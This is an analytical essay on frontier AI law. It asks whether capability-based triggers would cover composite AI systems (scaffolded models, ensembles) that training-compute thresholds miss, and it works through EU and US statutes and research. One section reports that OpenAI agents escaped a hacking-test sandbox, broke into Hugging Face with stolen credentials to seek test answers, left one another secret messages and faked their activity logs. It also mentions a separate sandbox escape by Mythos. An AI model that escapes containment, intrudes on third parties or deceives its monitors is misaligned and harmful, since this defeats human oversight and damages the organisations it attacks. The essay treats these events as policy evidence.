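# Whether capability-based triggers catch composite AI systems that training-compute triggers miss

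## Compute triggers, capability triggers and composite systems

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, which place extra duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. All four laws identify these models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. Many AI products, however, combine several models with search tools, databases and control software, and such a combination may be able to do things that none of its parts can do alone. Some proposals would therefore base the duties on what a model or system can do, as measured by tests, instead of on training computation.

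A trigger is the legal test that decides whether a model, system or company falls under a set of duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points to a parallel in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks of their services. The user count is the trigger and the risk assessment is the duty. The number identifies which platforms regulators should examine, not the point at which a platform becomes dangerous. A law can fail because its trigger covers the wrong companies or because its duties require too little of the right ones.

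A compute trigger fires when a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a fixed number. A capability trigger fires when a model or system reaches a set level, the pass mark, on tests of dangerous capability. Such a law might cover any system that completes a given share of a set of network-intrusion exercises without human help. An entity trigger fires on facts about a company, such as its revenue or research spending. The duty holder is whoever must comply once a trigger fires. Under a compute trigger, the duty holder is usually easy to identify because it is whoever trained the model. For a composite system, it could be the developer of one of the models, the firm that joined the parts, or the firm that runs the result.

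### How developers count training compute

A language model is a large collection of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts little by little as the model works through text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token costs roughly two operations per parameter on the way forward, when the model predicts what comes next, and four on the way back, when the training software works out how to adjust each parameter. For a model with P parameters and D training tokens, this gives

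C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large dense models, meaning those that use all their parameters on every token. One of the examples there is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

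A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. For example, 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation come to about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the developer judges the estimate accurate to within 30 per cent.

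Not everyone agrees on which computation belongs in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run on a broad body of data. They estimated that later fine-tuning takes about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training in most cases, but that was before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. EU and American laws, by contrast, include fine-tuning. The EU total also includes the generation of synthetic training data, and the American statutes also include reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

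### The lines now in law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The threshold remains in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a text consolidated to 27 July 2026 that includes the changes made by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

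A provider can rebut the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Under the guidelines, even good safeguards do not exempt a dangerous model, but they count towards meeting the provider's duties. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include capability.

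The American states set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not depend on what the model can do. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word. New York's governor signed the current version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act takes effect on the same day, although Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that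 many of its duties begin only in 2028.

In all three states, a company that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents. The heaviest duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the statutes define as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. The states have thus added an entity trigger, based on revenue, to the compute trigger. New York's original law used spending instead of revenue, covering developers that had spent over $5 million on computation for one frontier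 model and over $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The European compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the American one is 10^26, which covers far fewer models. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025, and adds that few of them exceed 10^26. By April 2026, tens more were on course to pass the European threshold, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported calls to update it.

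### Why legislators chose compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute trigger in October 2023, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal. President Trump later revoked the order, and California's governor vetoed an earlier state bill, SB 1047, that also used a compute trigger. The idea survived both setbacks, largely because of practical advantages that Heim and Koessler describe in detail.

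Training compute is a single number that a developer can easily calculate. The Commission gives a similar reason for using it to decide which models count as general-purpose. It considered a precise list of capabilities and tasks unworkable, whereas training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure.

Developers also know roughly how much computation a large training run will use before it starts, because such runs take months of planning and cost millions of dollars. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. The early estimate therefore matters for duties that are of little use after the fact, such as protecting a model from theft while it is still in training.

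It is hard to reduce training compute without losing capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and the size of a model's prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. A developer might lower a model's benchmark score to stay below a threshold without giving up much practical value, but cutting training compute would produce a weaker model for a given design and training method. This argument assumes that all the compute goes into one model, so it may not hold for composite systems. A developer that spreads the compute over several models lowers the figure for each, and scaling laws for single models do not establish how much capability the whole system then loses.

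Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how much computing it has sold a customer and can confirm the amount without seeing the customer's data or model design.

Finally, a high compute threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in computing and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Computing prices fall over time, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms.

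California wrote much of this reasoning into its statute. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. In its findings, the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

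The original case for compute was modest. Compute tracks prediction error, error tracks capability, and capability tracks risk, but each link is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They wanted a first filter to identify which models regulators should examine, with capability tests afterwards to decide which safeguards a developer needs. They also considered capability tests for the first step but rejected them, at least for the time being, because a first filter has to be easy to apply and available early.

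### Scaffolds, ensembles and composite systems

The boundary between a "model" and a "system" is not settled. Heim and Koessler define the model as the trained parameters and the source code, and the system as everything beyond that, including calls to other models. Under this definition, the compute thresholds in all four laws apply to models.

A composite system is an AI system made of one or more models joined to tools, memory, control software or each other. An example is a travel service in which one model interprets the customer's request, another compares timetables, and ordinary software takes the payment.

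A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and retry. In a coding assistant, the scaffold gives the model a bug report, runs the code the model writes, returns any error messages and repeats the cycle until the program works.

An ensemble consists of several models that pool their outputs or divide the work. For example, three models might answer the same medical question, and a short program then picks the answer that at least two of them gave.

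Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. If a user has a model attempt a mathematics problem a hundred times and keeps the best attempt, the inference compute rises roughly a hundredfold, but the training compute does not change. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a popular model's total inference compute can exceed its training compute by orders of magnitude. None of the four laws counts the inference compute that customers use.

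These additions also affect testing. Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get the best performance from a system through prompts, tools, scaffolds and budget. A model-level test examines one model in a setup the evaluator chooses, while a system-level test examines the composite system as its users encounter it. The same model can score quite differently in the two tests.

### Five models below the line

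Suppose that a company trains five language models, each with 70 billion parameters and each on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives, for each model,

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is below the European line and far below the American one. The company then links the five through a program that sends each task to the model best suited to it. Together the models took about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than three times the European line.

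That sum has no legal effect in the EU so long as the models stay separate. The European Commission asks providers to count all the computation that contributed to "the model's capabilities", and its rules for doing so do not cover models that merely run side by side. The Commission reads the word "model" broadly, but it ties each model to one large pre-training run and the development that follows from it. Five models trained to work as one product would therefore still count as five, because each has its own pre-training run. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, but it bases its enforcement on this interpretation.

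Compute does add up across models in some situations. If the company merged or averaged the parameters of its five models into one, it would have to count the training of all five, and the merged model's total of about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP would cross the threshold. Averaging works well mainly for models that share an ancestor, so this example illustrates the accounting more than it describes a likely product. The same rule applies when a developer starts a new model from the parameters of an old one.

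A developer must also count the computation one model uses to write private training data for another, including data the developer later discards. These amounts are small compared with the computation used in training. A 70-billion-parameter model, using about two operations per parameter for each token, needs some 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, roughly 2 per cent of what its own training took. In distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an older "parent", the developer may leave out the computation used to train the parent.

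Adding a scaffold does not change the training-compute count, because it involves no training. It also does not normally make the firm that adds it responsible for the model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant, and the test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For one of the five models, that would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A firm that builds a product around the models may still have duties under the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems, which do not depend on training compute.

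The American statutes lead to the same result. Their count covers the original training run and any later training the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", so it follows one line of descent rather than adding up a group of models. A composite system would have to be a foundation model that itself took more than 10^26 operations to train, although a lawyer might try to have it treated as a model because California and New York define an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "system". The company could link sixteen of its models, with a combined total just above 10^26, and still have no frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers in New York.

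## What compute triggers miss, and how much of it is composite

Linking several models together is only one way to build a capable system that stays below a compute threshold. A developer can also train a single model efficiently enough to make it highly capable with less compute than legislators expected, or someone can strengthen a finished model with a scaffold, tools or more inference compute.

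These gaps need different remedies, although critics of compute triggers often treat them as one failure. Legislators could cover an efficiently trained model, which is not a composite system, by lowering the compute threshold or by adopting a capability trigger that relies on model-level tests. A strengthened model and a combination of models are composite systems, and a lower threshold covers them only if it covers one of the models inside. Only a system-level test can show what a composite system can do as a whole.

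### Efficient single models

The best-documented miss concerns single models. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in a post that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year. According to IT之家's technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP.

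Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. Earlier counts of the models covered by American law may therefore be too high. Soon after California passed its statute, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts believed only a few models exceeded the threshold. If those analysts overestimated each model's compute, the true number was even smaller.

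*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, relays McCandlish's clarification that the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. American law also counts that stage, so the disclosure does not depend on a narrow way of counting.

A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations is therefore not a frontier model under the three state laws, so Anthropic need not publish a transparency report when it releases the model or report critical safety incidents that involve it. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above that threshold, and it may well have done so. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed 10^26. He also considered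 a case in which the first Fable 5 model took 3 × 10^26 operations and Anthropic's training methods then became three times as efficient, so the company could now train an equally capable model with 10^26. Both numbers are guesses, but they show how an unchanged law can stop covering models of the same capability within a year.

European law probably misses fewer of these models because its threshold is lower. McCandlish said that an American threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic has recommended since June 2026, would bring more Claude models under regulation. Some Claude models must therefore fall between the two thresholds, where the EU already presumes systemic risk.

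Smaller developers have reduced training compute much further. Magic, an American company that builds coding models, describes its training method in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It measured how well models predict unseen text in bits per byte, where a lower number means better prediction. On private computer code, its model scored 0.202, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. Magic's model took about one-fiftieth as much computation to train and cost roughly $0.5 million. Magic then used ten times as much computation, for about $4 million, to train a model that predicted text better than every openly available base model, meaning a model fresh from pre-training. Even this larger run used only a little over 10^24 operations, well below the European threshold.

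How much compute Magic's method saved depended on the type of text and the model it was compared with. Compared with DeepSeek's model, it was 48 times as efficient on code, 45 times on research papers and 127 times on worked mathematics. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it was only 15 times as efficient on mathematics. A legislator who wanted to adjust a compute threshold for better training methods would have no single conversion rate to use.

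A model that predicts text well is not yet a finished product. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss, the measure of error in text prediction, does not depend on reinforcement learning. Yet models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things, through reinforcement learning. Two base models with the same loss could therefore differ widely once their developers finish training them. Magic's result shows that a small budget can produce an excellent base model, but not that it can produce a dangerous one. The Claude disclosure is stronger evidence for legal purposes because it concerns finished models already on the market.

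Heim and Koessler's point that developers can't easily cut training compute without losing capability still holds for a given design and training method, but designs and methods keep changing. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI systems to speed up the search for more of them, even if training runs do not grow. He argued that regulators should look at what models can do as well as at the size of a single training run. His argument supports measuring capability, but testing each model on its own would be enough, so it gives no particular reason to test composite systems.

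Developers commonly measure frontier capability with a scaffold and tools in place, so a model's reputation partly reflects the software around it. McCandlish's figure shows how much computation went into the models, but not how much of their performance would remain without the tools.

### Single models strengthened after training

The standard way to express such gains comes from Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques that improve a model after its main training run, including tool use, better prompts, scaffolds and methods of choosing among several answers. For each technique they estimated a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a plain model trained with C operations scores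 S(C) on some test, and the improved version scores S′(C), the gain g is the number for which

S′(C) = S(g × C)

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 on the relevant tests, and some exceeded 20. Any extra training they required typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training cost.

This gain creates a gap in a compute trigger. With a threshold T and a gain g, any model trained with between T/g and T operations can match a plain model above the threshold. For the American threshold of 10^26 operations and a gain of 5, the gap runs from 2 × 10^25 to 10^26. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would perform, on that task, like a plain model trained with 2 × 10^26. But the gain applies only to the task on which the researchers measured it, and the survey covered models that are now several generations old.

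Later experiments changed the software around a model without altering the model's parameters. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues had a simple coding scaffold repeatedly rewrite its own program. They tested each new version on programming tasks and kept the useful ones to build on. The score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports to resolve in existing software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The researchers selected versions using these same benchmarks, so part of the gain may reflect a good fit to the tests. But the improved scaffold also improved results with other models, which a quirk of the original model would not explain.

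More inference compute can also help without a redesign. In *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), Anthropic reported two scores for Claude Opus 4 on a checked subset of the same bug-fixing benchmark. The model solved 72.5 per cent of the problems with a single attempt at each. The score rose to 79.4 per cent when the model made several attempts in parallel, software discarded any that broke existing tests, and a separate scoring model chose among the rest. The extra computation therefore removed about a quarter of the failures, though strictly speaking the second arrangement already combined two models.

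Results on hacking bear more directly on the dangers that frontier laws address. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget for an attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign that the gains were levelling off. The person running the attack needed more money to get this improvement, but no special skill. Eighteen months of progress in the models made a much larger difference. At the 10-million-token budget, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, completed 9.8.

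Some scaffolds add almost nothing. In *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the length of the tasks that the same models could complete with different scaffolds. Two popular commercial coding scaffolds did no better, within the margin of error, than the simpler ones METR normally uses. This is compatible with the large gains in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which started from a rudimentary scaffold, because a more elaborate scaffold may bring little further benefit once a model has a competent one. A single multiplier for "scaffolding" would therefore mislead a legislator, and the variation in scores between scaffolds also raises problems for any law that relies on tests.

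As scaffolds improve, a compute threshold no longer corresponds to a stable level of risk. The trigger may still work as a first filter, which only has to pick out the strongest models. If a good scaffold improves every model by a similar amount, the models above the threshold are still the strongest, and the law still covers them. But a scaffold could also make a model below the threshold skilled enough to break into a hospital's network, and that model would be dangerous even if a larger one with a similar scaffold were more capable.

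The law also misses less when the model inside the system is itself above the compute threshold, because that model's developer already has duties, though perhaps nobody has to evaluate the system another firm builds around it. If the model is below the threshold, nobody may have duties under the frontier law.

### Several models combined

The evidence on combining different models is thinner and more mixed. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2024) had several openly available models answer the same request. A second group of models received all the answers and wrote improved ones, and further rounds followed until one model produced the final reply. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges which of two replies is better, the combination scored 65.1 per cent, against 57.5 for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model.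 The combination included a version of Meta's Llama 3 with about the same size and training data as each of the five imaginary models below the European threshold.

Much of that apparent gain from combining weaker models came from using more inference compute and merging the results, which a developer can do with one model. In a later experiment, *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin, Xia and Jin, 2025) replaced the mixture with repeated answers from the single best model in the group and merged them by the same method. This version beat the mixture by 6.6 percentage points on the same benchmark. Using different models added variety but also worse answers, which usually lowered performance more than the variety raised it.

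Both experiments tested the quality of chat replies, so they provide little evidence about hacking or weapons. A combination could matter more where each model contributes something the others lack, such as a specialised skill or compliance with requests that a better model refuses. Showing that an ensemble outperforms its members is not enough to justify a trigger aimed at ensembles, because the best member might do as well if given the same tools and total inference budget. On present evidence, the composite systems that compute triggers most plausibly miss are single models with good scaffolds and large inference budgets.

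### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a running copy of a model that uses tools to pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision. California officials concluded that the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the event. Because SB 53 uses a compute trigger, the case is now part of the debate over whether such triggers work.

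According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block attacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained wider access and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with an internet connection. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in with the help of stolen credentials. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and shut down the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to its own test.

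At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. He was referring to SB 53's reporting requirements, not the 10^26 compute threshold. A spokesperson for the office later explained that the law does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

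The obstacle lay in the definition of a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature put four kinds of event into it:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
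- a frontier model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The intrusion killed and injured nobody, and no public account puts the damage near the statute's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the incident falls under the statute's deception category. The statute excludes safety evaluations only from that category, and only where the developer designed the evaluation to bring out the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking. KQED describes a broader exclusion, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation found that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which at least resembles deception aimed at defeating monitoring.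 METR and Redwood Research published those findings in late August, after the hearing. A lawyer could argue that this behaviour made the incident reportable, but the state would still have to accept that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

It is unknown whether the compute threshold would also have excluded the incident. The reporting duty applies only to incidents involving frontier models, so the answer depends on the models' training compute. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released, but there is no public compute figure for either. IT之家 reports McCandlish's claim that reliance on the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, so his claim can't establish that OpenAI's models fell below the threshold. Even if they did, removing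 the threshold would not have made the incident reportable, because on the state's reading it was not a critical safety incident.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. That bill also used the 10^26 threshold. If Wiener is right, the models exceeded the threshold, and the bills' coverage differed because they required different things of developers. He has an interest in defending the vetoed bill, but his view fits the state's explanation better than McCandlish's does.

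The remedies now under discussion mostly concern duties as well. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that such safeguards are expensive, so the request could hold back OpenAI's competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motive, such a rule would address the gap the incident exposed without changing which models count as frontier models.

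California's own proposals are broader. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report the state released in November, recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It also calls for baseline standards for all AI companies, which could reach developers that the compute threshold now leaves out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, likewise urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

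The attackers qualify as a composite system. Reports differ on whether two or three models took part, but they ran as many separate agents with tools and a shared means of communication. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a common message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Critics of compute triggers worry most about modest models that become dangerous only in combination, and this case is far from that because the models were among OpenAI's strongest. At least one was stronger than anything the company had released.

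Other escapes suggest that an attack of this kind does not need many agents. KQED reports that in a separate incident, a single unreleased OpenAI model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Mythos did so, then found a further route to the wider internet. Both escapes involved one model with tools. The message board may have made the Hugging Face attack larger or faster, but investigators would have to give one agent the same tools and total budget to learn whether the board made the attack possible. The agents formed the group during the test without OpenAI planning it, so an evaluation of the system as designed could have missed the feature that made it an ensemble.

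## How a capability trigger is defined

A compute trigger is little more than a number and a rule for counting operations. A capability trigger has more parts, and each can change which companies a law covers. For the earlier example of a law based on network-intrusion exercises, the drafter would have to specify what is tested, which ability counts as dangerous, which tasks are used, what elicitation is allowed, what the pass mark is, when testing happens and what legal consequence follows.

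The object is either a model or a composite system as its users receive it. In the example, the ability is breaking into computer networks, and the tasks are the exercises used to test it. Two drafters could agree on the ability and still write very different laws by choosing different tasks. One might test whether a system can steal a password from a single badly protected practice machine, while the other might test whether it can complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

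Elicitation rules determine which prompts, tools, scaffolds and budgets evaluators may use. The pass mark might be 60 per cent of the exercises, or one complete intrusion in ten attempts. Evaluators could run the tests once before release, at fixed intervals, or after every substantial change to the system.

The legal consequence can range from a short report to a delayed release, and it affects the other choices. If the only duty is to file a report, a false alarm does a company little harm, so the drafter can set a low pass mark. If the duty keeps a product off the market, the drafter needs a higher mark or better tests.

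### The set of allowed setups

A setup is one particular combination of prompts, tools, scaffold and budget. Let E be the set of setups that a law allows evaluators to use, q(x, e) the score that object x gets on the tasks in setup e, and m the pass mark. The trigger fires if

max q(x, e) ≥ m, over all e in E

Evaluators try x in every allowed setup, keep the best score and compare it with the pass mark. Adding a setup to E can't lower the best score, because the earlier setups still count. If the pass mark stays the same, the trigger therefore covers at least as many models or systems as before.

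Suppose the pass mark is 60 per cent of the intrusion exercises. A model completes 20 per cent when it receives only a description of each task, 45 per cent with a simple scaffold and a command line, and 65 per cent with a better scaffold and ten times the token budget. Adding a second model to check the first one's work raises the score to 70 per cent. The same model sets off the trigger if the law allows evaluators to use the better scaffold and larger budget, but not if it limits them to the first two setups. They may add the checking model only if the law treats another model as part of the setup.

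A law can cover composite systems in two ways. It can apply to models and allow testing in a wide range of setups, which makes the model's developer responsible for what others could build with it, or it can apply to systems and have evaluators test each one as its users encounter it. Whether the law says "model" or "system" matters less than its rules on elicitation. If a law on systems made evaluators replace each product's own scaffold with a standard one, it would miss much of what the product's builder had added. A law on models that allowed a wide range of setups would cover many systems through the models inside them.

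Evaluators can't test a model with every possible scaffold, so their best score is only a lower limit on what the model can do, and someone may publish a better scaffold a month after the test. According to *Recital 111*, in the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer after its release or when the firms that deploy it interact with it. A drafter who wants the trigger to cover composite systems therefore has to decide when evaluators will retest.

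### Thresholds for risk, outcomes and general ability

Frontier developers already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which set out when they will add safeguards. These were the most common type of threshold in such frameworks in February 2025, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The brief applies the term "capability threshold" to both models and systems. Its example is an AI system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The example contains no number, so someone at the company has to judge whether the test results fit the description. The Forum said it was still an open question how to decide that a model has crossed a threshold.

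In California, New York and Illinois, these private thresholds can become legally binding, because a large frontier developer must follow the framework it publishes. But they can't bring new companies under the law, because that duty applies only to developers that have already crossed the compute and revenue thresholds. Reaching a capability threshold in the framework only changes what such a developer must do next.

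A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. It might allow no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year that a system causes an attack with 50 deaths. Aviation regulators set such limits as a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, drawing on accident data and well-understood failure modes. Frontier AI has no comparable record, which is the Forum's main reason for considering capability thresholds more practical. But a capability score leaves out the circumstances of use. A hacking system gets the same score whether it is on open sale or restricted to a hospital's security staff, even though the restricted system poses less risk.

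Outcome thresholds start from an event that must not happen, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. The developer describes ways someone could use a model to cause it and tests whether the model would uniquely enable any of them. If criminals could carry out the plan just as well with existing tools, the model would stay below the threshold. A capability trigger would fire regardless of what other tools exist, unless its drafter built that comparison into the tasks.

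General benchmarks measure broad abilities such as answering science questions or writing short programs. A high score is a reason to examine a model more closely but does not show that the model can do any particular dangerous thing. The distinction matters for European law because its capability definition concerns general ability.

### Pass marks that follow the best models

The AI Act has had a capability test from the start, although the compute threshold gets most of the attention. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. It applies to models and includes no numerical threshold or list of dangerous abilities. Article 51 requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks, but does not specify which ones. In practice, the test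 used instead is the presumption that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have these capabilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this part of the law the "compute threshold condition".

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, showed how an authority could turn the definition into a calculation. They wrote as outside experts for the Commission's research service, and the Commission has not adopted their proposal as its position. They collected the scores of more than 30 models on four public benchmarks and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the researchers treated this combination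 as a measure of general capability. It came to

score = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

where a, b, c and d are a model's results on the four benchmarks, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. The letter a stands for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options, and b for GPQA-diamond, whose questions can take a human expert more than half an hour. The other two are MATH-level-5 (c), a set of hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval (d), a set of programming exercises. The pass mark is the score of a reference model that the authority considers borderline. For illustration the researchers used GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

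A model with results of 72, 45, 50 and 85 per cent, in that order, scores 0.93, just below the trigger threshold. If it answered 50 per cent of the GPQA-diamond questions correctly instead of 45, it would score 1.09 and the trigger would fire. Weak models would not have to take every test. In the illustrative version, a model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing.

The proposal fixes the setups tightly, so E in the formula contains only one for each benchmark. On the question benchmarks, the model reasons step by step and sees no worked examples. Hobbhahn and colleagues would add two benchmarks for agents, one on fixing software and one on machine-learning tasks, with a scaffold that needs only a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. They argue that the best possible scaffold is unnecessary because the aim is to compare models. Such a test can rank models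 fairly, but it provides little information about a product whose strength comes from an elaborate scaffold or from several models working together.

The researchers thought HumanEval might already be too easy to separate the leading models by May 2025, and recommended revising the benchmarks, the pass mark and the instructions every six months. They also warned that the choice of benchmarks limits what the score can mean, since coding tests, for example, would be no use for assessing biological capabilities.

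Raising the pass mark as the best models improve also changes which models the law covers, because an older model can fall below the mark without becoming any less capable. Suppose only the most advanced model can break into hospital networks this year, but in two years fifty cheaper models can do so and the best models are far more capable. A strictly relative definition would then cover the best models and leave out the fifty. That might be acceptable if hospitals had used the better models to secure their networks by then, but the definition doesn't depend on whether they have.

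The same difficulty affects an American proposal. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, calls on Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a "dynamic definition" of frontier models in consultation with industry and update it regularly. The proposal refers to models and sets no numerical threshold, so the agency would choose both the tests and the pass mark. It argues partly that compute thresholds will soon cover too many models, citing an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

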